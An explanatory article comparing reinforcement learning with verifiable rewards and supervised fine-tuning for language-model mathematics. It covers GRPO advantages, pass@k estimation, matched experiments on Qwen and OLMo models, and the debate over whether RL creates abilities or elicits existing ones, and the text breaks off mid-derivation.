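# Why reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on mathematics: what changes inside language models

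## The two training methods and the question

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways to further train a language model after it has learned to predict text. In mathematics, where a program can check a final answer, models trained with RL often score higher than copies of the same model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Researchers have compared the answers, weights and internal activity of the two kinds of model to find out why. Much of their disagreement is over whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it reliably use abilities it already had (called elicitation).

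### From base model to problem solver

Both methods start from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At each position, the network outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To generate an answer, a program randomly draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer ends. A complete answer generated this way is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, the model can get the same problem right in one rollout and wrong in another.

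In SFT, the developer collects problems with written-out solutions, usually produced by a stronger model, and trains the model to predict each solution token by token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, used 100,000 examples from the public NuminaMath-CoT collection. When the solutions are the stronger model's reasoning traces, researchers call the procedure distillation and the stronger model the teacher. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a well-known case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported that these models outperformed small models it had trained directly with RL, so SFT can beat RL when the teacher is good enough.

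Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the right final answer to each problem, not a written solution. The model samples its own solutions, called rollouts. A checker compares each final answer with the right one, and training makes the successful rollouts more probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR to a base model with no SFT beforehand. The company rewarded correct answers and the required format but did not grade the intermediate reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. After 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

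### The same gradient with different text and weights

Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a solution and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that solution. SFT minimises a loss over a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of problems and reference solutions $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

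RL maximises the expected reward $r(x,y)$ of solutions that the model itself samples:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The two look quite unlike each other until one asks which way each moves the weights:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,1\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

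The RL line is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next token. In both lines, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that makes a text more probable. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so both methods work by raising or lowering the log-probabilities of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced the most common RLVR algorithm, expresses SFT and RL in one general formula. The two parts that matter here are the source of the text and the coefficient on each token.

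The plainer difference is where the training text comes from. In SFT, it comes from another source, so the model learns to continue prefixes it might never have produced. In RL, the current model generates the text, which makes the training on-policy.

For SFT, the coefficient is always 1. A training step raises the reference token's logit in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability (*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, 2026). The increase is therefore proportional to 0.1 for a reference token at 90% probability and to 0.99 for one at 1%. As a result, SFT changes the logits most where the model gave the teacher's token a low probability, whether that token expresses a key idea or is only a choice of wording.

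Wu and colleagues make the same point by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. Suppose the model samples its own solutions, receives a reward of 1 only for reproducing the reference word for word, and has that reward multiplied by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. On average this gives exactly the SFT gradient, because the factor cancels the probability of sampling the solution. Real RL has no such factor, so it reinforces a correct solution only as often as the model samples it. If the model writes a solution about one time in a thousand, RL reinforces it at about that rate, while SFT would reinforce it at full strength on every pass through the data if it were the reference.

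Wu and colleagues then tested whether the weighting matters by multiplying the SFT loss on each token by that token's current probability. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five maths benchmarks. Ordinary SFT raised this to 18.0%, and the reweighted version raised it to 31.6%. Both runs used the same teacher solutions, so at least part of SFT's weakness in that set-up came from how it weighted their tokens.

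### One step of GRPO

With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the plain policy gradient raises correct rollouts and has no direct push against wrong ones. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, marks on a curve instead. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem and gives each an advantage, its reward $r_i$ measured against the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

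$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the step moves probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, because rarer successes get more weight.

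GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct rollout and discourages the good steps in a rollout that went wrong only in its last line. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this credit-assignment problem to the reward arriving only at the end of the answer. Over many rollouts, useless tokens should appear about equally often in correct and incorrect answers, so their effects should cancel out.

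If all 8 rollouts are right, or all 8 wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the comparison has nothing to contribute. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a neat general version. When $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the update equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

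where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for the correct and the wrong rollouts. The multiplier is 0.433 for 2 of 8, peaks at 0.5 for an even split, and is zero for a unanimous group. The result is exact for the first update after sampling, with the algorithm's brakes (below) left out.

Unanimous groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, are common. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 problems, each attempted 64 times, to calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would give no training signal. With groups of 64, the share would still be 17%. These figures are for a fixed model, and the share changes as a model improves during training. *DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, handles this by sampling extra problems and discarding every unanimous group.

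The all-wrong case matters most for the question of new abilities. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time. If it never solves the problem, no group size helps. The model can then learn directly from that problem only after something else, such as practice on easier problems that changes the same weights, leads to a first success.

GRPO restrains changes to the model in two ways. The first is clipping, which stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set ratio. *DAPO* points out that with the usual ratio of 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the next round of sampling, while a token at 90% has a cap of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore slows the rise of tokens to which the base model gives low probability, so *DAPO* raises the upper limit. The second is a penalty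 on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. DeepSeek weighted this penalty at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 0.001 for R1-Zero, and *DAPO* drops it.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual benchmark score is pass@1, the chance that a single rollout is right. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is also the quantity $J$ that plain RL maximises. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is right. For a single problem with success chance $p$ per attempt, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) writes it as

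$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 15% with 8 attempts, 73% with 64, and 99.4% with 256. The same problem looks unsolvable at $k=1$ and easy at $k=256$, even though the model hasn't changed. If RL raises $p$ from 2% to 80%, pass@1 rises by 78 percentage points and pass@256 barely changes.

Nobody knows the true $p$, so it has to come from samples. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed. Their remedy is to draw $n \ge k$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

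$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ rollouts that contain no correct rollout. With 8 rollouts, 2 of them correct, and $k=4$, the fraction is 15/70, so the estimate is 79%, while the naive formula gives 68%. Researchers average the estimate over the problems in a benchmark.

Pass@k comparisons between a base model and a trained one can mislead in two ways. First, the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are, depends on $k$. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best at $k=1$ and 0.8 at $k=100$, so using a single temperature can favor one of the models being compared. Second, failing every attempt at a problem is weak evidence that a model can't solve it, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

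### The parts of a transformer

Pass@k measures only a model's answers. To study how the model produces them, researchers need names for the parts of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector is a list of 3,584 numbers and the stack has 28 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into logits for the next token. Because layers pass information on by adding to the stream, an experimenter can record it at any depth, add another vector to it, or look for directions in it that represent recognisable things. Sparse autoencoders are tools for finding such directions.

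Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current token's residual stream. When a model writes the last line of a calculation, attention lets it retrieve a number from five lines above. Each layer has many heads in parallel, and some have identifiable functions.

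The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on one position at a time. It expands that position's vector into a much larger set of units, adjusts how active each unit is, and compresses the result back to the original size. Researchers often locate stored facts and basic operations in the MLP, though its role overlaps with that of attention.

Full fine-tuning by either method changes only the numbers in the matrices, not this layout. Whatever RL adds must therefore come from changes in what the existing attention heads retrieve, what the MLPs output, or the final scores given to candidate tokens.

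### What "new capability" could mean

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research with conflicting findings on whether RL only uncovers abilities latent in the base model or leads to solutions absent from it. Some of the disagreement is about wording, since "new capability" can mean at least three things.

On the most demanding interpretation, the model learns a new elementary skill, such as inverting a number modulo a prime. The evidence would be a test of that operation alone, which the trained model passes and the base model fails regardless of the wording or the number of attempts. One would also expect the trained network to contain a feature or component with no counterpart in the base model.

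A new combination of old skills is a weaker kind of novelty. The base model can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ but fails to compute $f(g(x))$, while the trained model succeeds. Demonstrating this requires showing that the base model succeeds on each piece and fails on the whole even at large $k$. Testing combinations that were absent from training also helps, since the model could have memorised the ones it was trained on.

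The explanation that assumes the least is that RL makes the model use its existing skills more reliably. The base model already solves a problem occasionally, and RL makes it succeed regularly, so pass@1 rises while pass@k at large $k$ stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* reported roughly this pattern in 2024. Its RL model beat the SFT model it started from on a majority vote over rollouts but not on pass@k, and the paper concluded that RL had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely. It also suggested that RL may have gone no further because all the RL questions came from the earlier SFT stage.

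Experiments designed to separate the readings have produced mixed results. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions without seeing them composed, and RL then helped the models acquire the unseen compositions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared RL and SFT models using pass@k up to $k=512$. When SFT had taught only the component skills, the RL model stayed well ahead of the SFT model even at 512 attempts. RL only made good reasoning paths more likely when SFT had already covered the composite task.

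By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chained arithmetic problems over a finite field and found that RL extended their ability from two-part chains to longer ones only if SFT had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had each sub-skill. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths tests that scores isolated skills, combined skills and new strategies separately, found that RL brought strong gains on isolated skills, often to above 69% accuracy. These gains did not carry over reliably to combined skills, and accuracy was near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

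The arithmetic of GRPO offers one possible way to reconcile these results. If the starting model composes two skills correctly even once in a few hundred attempts, some groups contain both right and wrong answers, and RL can amplify the right ones. If it almost never does, nearly every group is all wrong and gives RL nothing to amplify. Whether RL can teach composition may then depend on how close to zero the starting success rate was, which differs between artificial tasks.

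The border between combination and reliability is also less sharp than the definitions imply. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing the solution is about one in a million, and even 256 attempts have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including a success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. On a pass@k plot the problem then looks newly solvable, although the model could already do every step and only became more reliable at them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a scale instead of a yes-or-no question, running from behaviour that is already probable, through rare but reachable behaviour, to behaviour that needs a changed search process or information from outside.

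So pass@k cannot settle the matter alone. We also need other evidence, such as the structure of the solutions and the effects of intervening on the base model. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle of reaching a target number from a handful of given ones, and drew each solution as a tree of sub-calculations. The trained models succeeded with tree shapes that were absent from training, which pass@k does not reveal. As for interventions, if changing a few of the base model's tokens, or adding one vector to its residual stream, recovers most of the trained model's accuracy, then the base model must already have had the skills for the rest of the solution.

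## How large the RL advantage is when model and data are matched

Publicly released RL and SFT models usually differ in base model, training problems and length of training, so their scores are weak evidence about the two methods. A fairer test is to train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with each method. In the best-known tests of this kind, the RL copy scores a few points higher in mathematics, and its lead is often much larger outside mathematics. Later experiments closed most of the gap by changing which solutions SFT used, how many there were and how long training lasted.

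### Matched comparisons on Qwen models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with RL on the same 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the reasoning traces, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final answer. For RL, they used GRPO with 8 rollouts per problem. Each run went through the problems once. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three tests are maths, and the other five are multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and everyday knowledge.

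| Test | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME24 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
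| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

RL beats SFT in every row, but some of the maths gaps are small enough to be due to chance. MATH500 has 500 problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The 4B model's gap of 8.6 points is about three standard errors, but the 7B model's gap of 2.2 points is less than one.

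AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the SFT model's 13.3% and the RL model's 26.7% correspond to 4 and 8 problems solved. Even if the RL model solved the same four problems as the SFT model plus four more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. Shi and colleagues describe the AIME scores as averages of ten runs, but every score is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be from a single run.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled those 47,000 problems and applied nearly the same recipe to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one SFT model on outputs from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where it writes a long exploratory trace before answering, and another on outputs from the same teacher with thinking switched off. They tested each model on four maths tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and four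 tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

| Average score | Base | SFT, thinking off | SFT, thinking on | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 32.2 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

These averages come from the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.

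In maths, the RL model leads the better SFT model by about 4 points, while SFT gained 22 points over the base model. More than half of the lead comes from OlympiadBench. On the other three maths tests, the lead is between 1.0 and 3.7 points. The SFT model scored 25.0 on OlympiadBench, below the base model's 27.9, which is odd because SFT raised the AIME24 score from 13.0 to 52.0. Huan and colleagues ran OlympiadBench with different software from the other tests, so the SFT model may have lost points for how it presented its answers.

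Switching on the teacher's thinking mode raised the SFT model's maths average by about 17 points, roughly four times the gap between that model and RL. SFT can use such varied training data that a single figure for RL's advantage over it means little.

### Larger gaps outside mathematics

Both teams trained only on maths, but the largest gaps between RL and SFT are on tests of other skills. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's CommonsenseQA score from 77.6 to 30.1, while RL lowered it only to 76.1. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, Huan and colleagues' thinking SFT model fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while their RL model rose slightly to 70.0.

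Both teams describe such drops as forgetting, but some of the scores look more like a failure to answer in the expected form. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so random guessing gets 20%, which is what the 4B model scored both before and after SFT. Its rise to 50.5% with RL may partly mean that it had started to choose between the options at all. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about made-up content, the thinking SFT model scored 2.3%. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the model's answers.

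The losses still matter, since users also need answers in the requested form. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has lost knowledge or only picked up a habit of writing long traces.

Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 released models, using a transferability index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in maths. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, and four of the five RL models had a positive one. The sign of the index is informative, but its size can be misleading. For other reasoning tasks, the non-thinking SFT model had an index of 741.5, against 79.6 for RL. The SFT model had improved little in maths, which made the divisor small, and its planning score had risen from a very low 10.7 to 69.3.

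### How far each method moved the model

To find out what explained these scores, Huan and colleagues measured how much training had changed each model. They first compared hidden states, the activations inside the network. They ran the same questions through the base and trained models, projected each layer's activations onto their two main directions of variation, and measured the distance between the two models' average positions.

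On maths questions, the shift was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for thinking SFT. On non-reasoning questions, it was nearly the same for both, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though RL raised scores on those questions and thinking SFT more than halved them. Non-thinking SFT shifted much more, by 113.7, but kept more of its non-reasoning performance than thinking SFT did. The size of the shift is therefore a poor predictor of which model will lose ability.

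The methods differ more clearly in their outputs. On MATH500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for non-thinking SFT. On IFEval, it was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for non-thinking SFT. Some researchers link low KL divergence to less forgetting. The team also checked where the base model ranked each token that the trained models generated. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for non-thinking SFT. Most of the RL model's text was therefore close to what the base model would have written at the same point.

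On a short word problem about the weights of invented creatures, 15 tokens in the RL model's answer had a different rank under the base model, compared with 390 for the thinking SFT model. For a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158, and the SFT model's shifted tokens included "Wait" many times. These raw counts exaggerate the difference per token, because a model trained on long traces tends to write longer answers. The small number of changes in the RL model fits the view that RL mostly elicits existing abilities, but doesn't prove it, because a few changed tokens could still express a new idea.

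### A comparison in which SFT gained more

All the maths scores so far come from Qwen models, which can improve at maths even when the rewards are random, so a test on another model family is useful. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public, on the same school-level maths questions. They trained one with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces and the other with RL, using GRPO. Both runs had the same batch size and random seed, and most other settings were equal.

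RL improved the MATH500 score modestly, and SFT improved it slightly more. Both methods lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, and SFT lowered it more. No version solved more than a very small share of the AIME24 problems. SFT also lowered scores more than RL did on most knowledge tests, though not on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

RL had some handicaps in this experiment. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had already gone through RLVR, so the easiest gains may have been gone. Memory limits also capped RL rollouts at 1,500 tokens, while SFT examples could run to 4,096. The choice of questions mattered more than any other setting. In early trials on mostly olympiad problems, models of 2 billion parameters or fewer failed so often that they never improved, as expected, since GRPO has no signal when every rollout is wrong. The team switched to easier questions to get RL to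 work, which may also have limited what SFT could learn.

Rajani and colleagues then measured the overall size of the change in each weight matrix after training. Under both methods, the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier positions an attention head reads from, changed most, especially in the middle layers. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, changed less. One interpretation is that training changes which tokens the heads read from but leaves the information they pass on mostly as it was.

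SFT's changes were much larger and extended further into the middle-layer MLPs, where earlier research had located stored facts. The team suspected this was why SFT hurt the knowledge tests, and froze parts of the network during SFT to check. When they froze the MLPs in layers 20 to 26, the MATH500 score held steady and the GPQA-Diamond score rose above its starting value, but other tests got worse. When they trained only the queries and keys, the MATH500 score fell below its starting value. The matrices that change most are evidently not sufficient for the improvement. The explanation for the lost knowledge is still a guess.

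The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, also makes the weights harder to compare. It was fifty times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001), which would be expected to move the SFT model's weights further whatever the training signal. Raising the RL rate tenfold made the rewards collapse after about 100 steps. Tighter limits on each update made training somewhat steadier, but the resulting model did worse on every benchmark. Shi and colleagues and Huan and colleagues used the same two learning rates, so their measurements of how far each method moves a model have the same problem. Using one rate for both methods would be no fairer, because at least one would train badly.

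### Better teachers and longer training

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 beat one trained with RL alone, but it learned from a much larger teacher that had itself been trained with RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, notes that distillation can beat RL at reasoning in relatively small models. A teacher can supply solutions that a small model almost never samples on its own.

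Researchers may also stop SFT too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 thinking traces from Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers. After one pass through the data (one epoch), they saw the familiar pattern of much better maths and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they kept training for eight epochs, scores on several of the other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. The final IFEval score was 68.9, against 64.2 for the base model, and the score on the coding test LiveCodeBench was 55.1, against 37.5. Huan and colleagues had stopped SFT after 1.5 epochs, when both scores were below the base model's.

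The longer run scored 95.1 on MATH500 and 66.0 on AIME24, higher than the 87.8 and 55.7 of Huan and colleagues' RL model. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Ren and colleagues trained no RL model of their own and scored the untrained base model at 77.8 on MATH500, where Huan and colleagues got 60.4. That 17-point difference, for the same weights on the same test, is larger than RL's lead on any maths test in the Qwen comparisons above, excluding the SFT model trained with thinking off. Base models are sensitive to the prompt and often present answers badly, so some of the maths gain from either method probably comes just from learning to finish with a readable answer.

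The quality of the solutions also matters. When Ren and colleagues replaced the verified traces with solutions from NuminaMath, the MATH500 score fell to 74.8, below the base model's. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of data in the experiment where ordinary SFT barely improved on its base model, so the solutions, as well as the weighting of tokens, may partly explain their weak SFT result. The base model's strength also mattered. Training on the verified traces raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7 to 66.0 on AIME24, but raised InternLM2.5-20B, an older and larger model, only from 1.7 to 16.7.

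### Giving SFT the text that RL produces

The claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). The paper tested both methods on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a navigation task, and changed the rules or visual conditions between training and testing. RL's gains carried over to the unfamiliar versions, while SFT struggled with them. However, the RL model had already gone through SFT, which the researchers found it needed to produce answers in a stable format, so it had the benefit of both methods. Neither task resembles a standard maths benchmark.

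Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of the difference comes from the training text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 maths problems using GRPO with 8 rollouts per problem. Then they fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on one correct solution per problem, written either by the stronger Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained model.

In maths, RL's advantage over SFT disappeared. Over five tests, the base model averaged 42.7 and the RL model 50.9. Averages calculated from the individual scores were 50.3 for SFT on the stronger model's solutions and 51.3 for SFT on the RL model's solutions. Over twelve tests outside maths, RL still led with an average of 43.8, against 34.9 and 38.7 for the two SFT models, respectively.

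Answer format again accounts for much of that lead. MMLU-Pro gives up to ten options per question, and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions got 1.1% right, far worse than guessing, and 0.8% on a variant of the test. These two tests contribute about 6 of the 9 points by which it trails RL. On the other ten tests, RL averages 44.7 and SFT 41.7.

Hou and colleagues next matched the quantity of text. RL had trained on 8 rollouts per problem and SFT on one, so they built SFT sets of about 138,000 rollouts, with as many right and wrong answers per problem as in RL. Outside maths, SFT on the RL model's rollouts now scored 43.7, level with RL's 43.8, while SFT on the same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B scored 36.7. A mixture with 90% from the RL model scored 44.4. They present this as better than RL, but the standard error of each average is about 0.4 and they did not repeat the training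 runs. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on the RL model's rollouts scored 42.1, against 42.5 for RL.

About 99,000 of those rollouts had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to imitate them in full. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct ones brought no improvement. Two language models graded a sample of the wrong rollouts and judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases, so much of it was still worth imitating.

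The earlier comparisons had the same imbalance in the amount of training data. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, RL generated about 376,000 rollouts, while SFT had at most 47,000 traces. Huan and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem, which widens the difference further. Both teams matched the problems, but RL still used far more text and computation.

Hou and colleagues' result suggests that much of RL's advantage comes from the text it trains on, which is plentiful and close to what the base model would write. The result doesn't show that SFT could have succeeded without RL, because the most useful solutions came from a model that RL had already improved.

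Researchers also haven't settled how much SFT makes a fair comparison with RL. Hou and colleagues found that three passes over 39,623 correct rollouts worked less well outside maths than one pass over the full 138,000, with similar compute. Ren and colleagues found nearly the opposite with long thinking traces. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a score of 61.7 on AIME24, while one pass over 20,000, with the same number of training steps, gave 48.0. The two teams used different base models, learning rates and kinds of solution, and nobody has run both tests in one set-up.

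## Repeated sampling: could the base model already solve the problems?

A higher score for single answers shows that training made a model right more often, but not whether the base model could have found the same answers with more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base and RL-trained models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained ones. The paper was a best-paper runner-up at the NeurIPS conference, and many later studies try to explain or dispute its result.

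### The crossing curves

Most of the RL models in the study came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection. It includes versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and of Llama-3.1-8B, all trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The study also included two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. Each base model and its trained copy received the same prompt, without worked examples, and used a sampling temperature of 0.6.

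On all six maths benchmarks, the RL models led at $k=1$ and the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME24, Oat-Zero and DAPO scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models at $k=1$, but the base models still overtook them at larger $k$.

To see when this happens, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it as training progressed. The held-out problems in the table come from the same collection.

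| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the pass@1 gain on held-out problems and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. All six RL algorithms the team compared beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500 by a small margin, and three of them did so on the held-out problems. After a short run, the RL and base models are roughly tied at large $k$, and the clear losses come with longer training.

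Yue and colleagues concluded from the curves that the base model already contains every reasoning path the RL model uses, and so limits what RL can achieve. To support this, they compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

The other check used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This check covered only two problems, and a rare but decisive token can have little effect on an average. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%. Swapping individual tokens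 between the two models tests the effect of such tokens more directly.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Oat-Zero, its RL version, and with a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Unlike Oat-Zero, the distilled model stayed well above the base model along the whole pass@k curve, and the team concluded that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns that the base model lacks. However, the distilled model was trained on different data from Oat-Zero, and on far more of it. The result shows that a small model can gain coverage from a stronger one, but it doesn't explain how the stronger one, itself trained with RL, got its abilities.

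### Lucky answers and varied answers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled solutions has the correct final answer, however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that writes many different wrong solutions will sometimes reach the right answer.

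In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, DAPO-32B, an RL model that Yue and colleagues had tested, outperformed its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

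They also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the model reasons correctly, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance of one after faulty reasoning. If groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers, the expected advantages are

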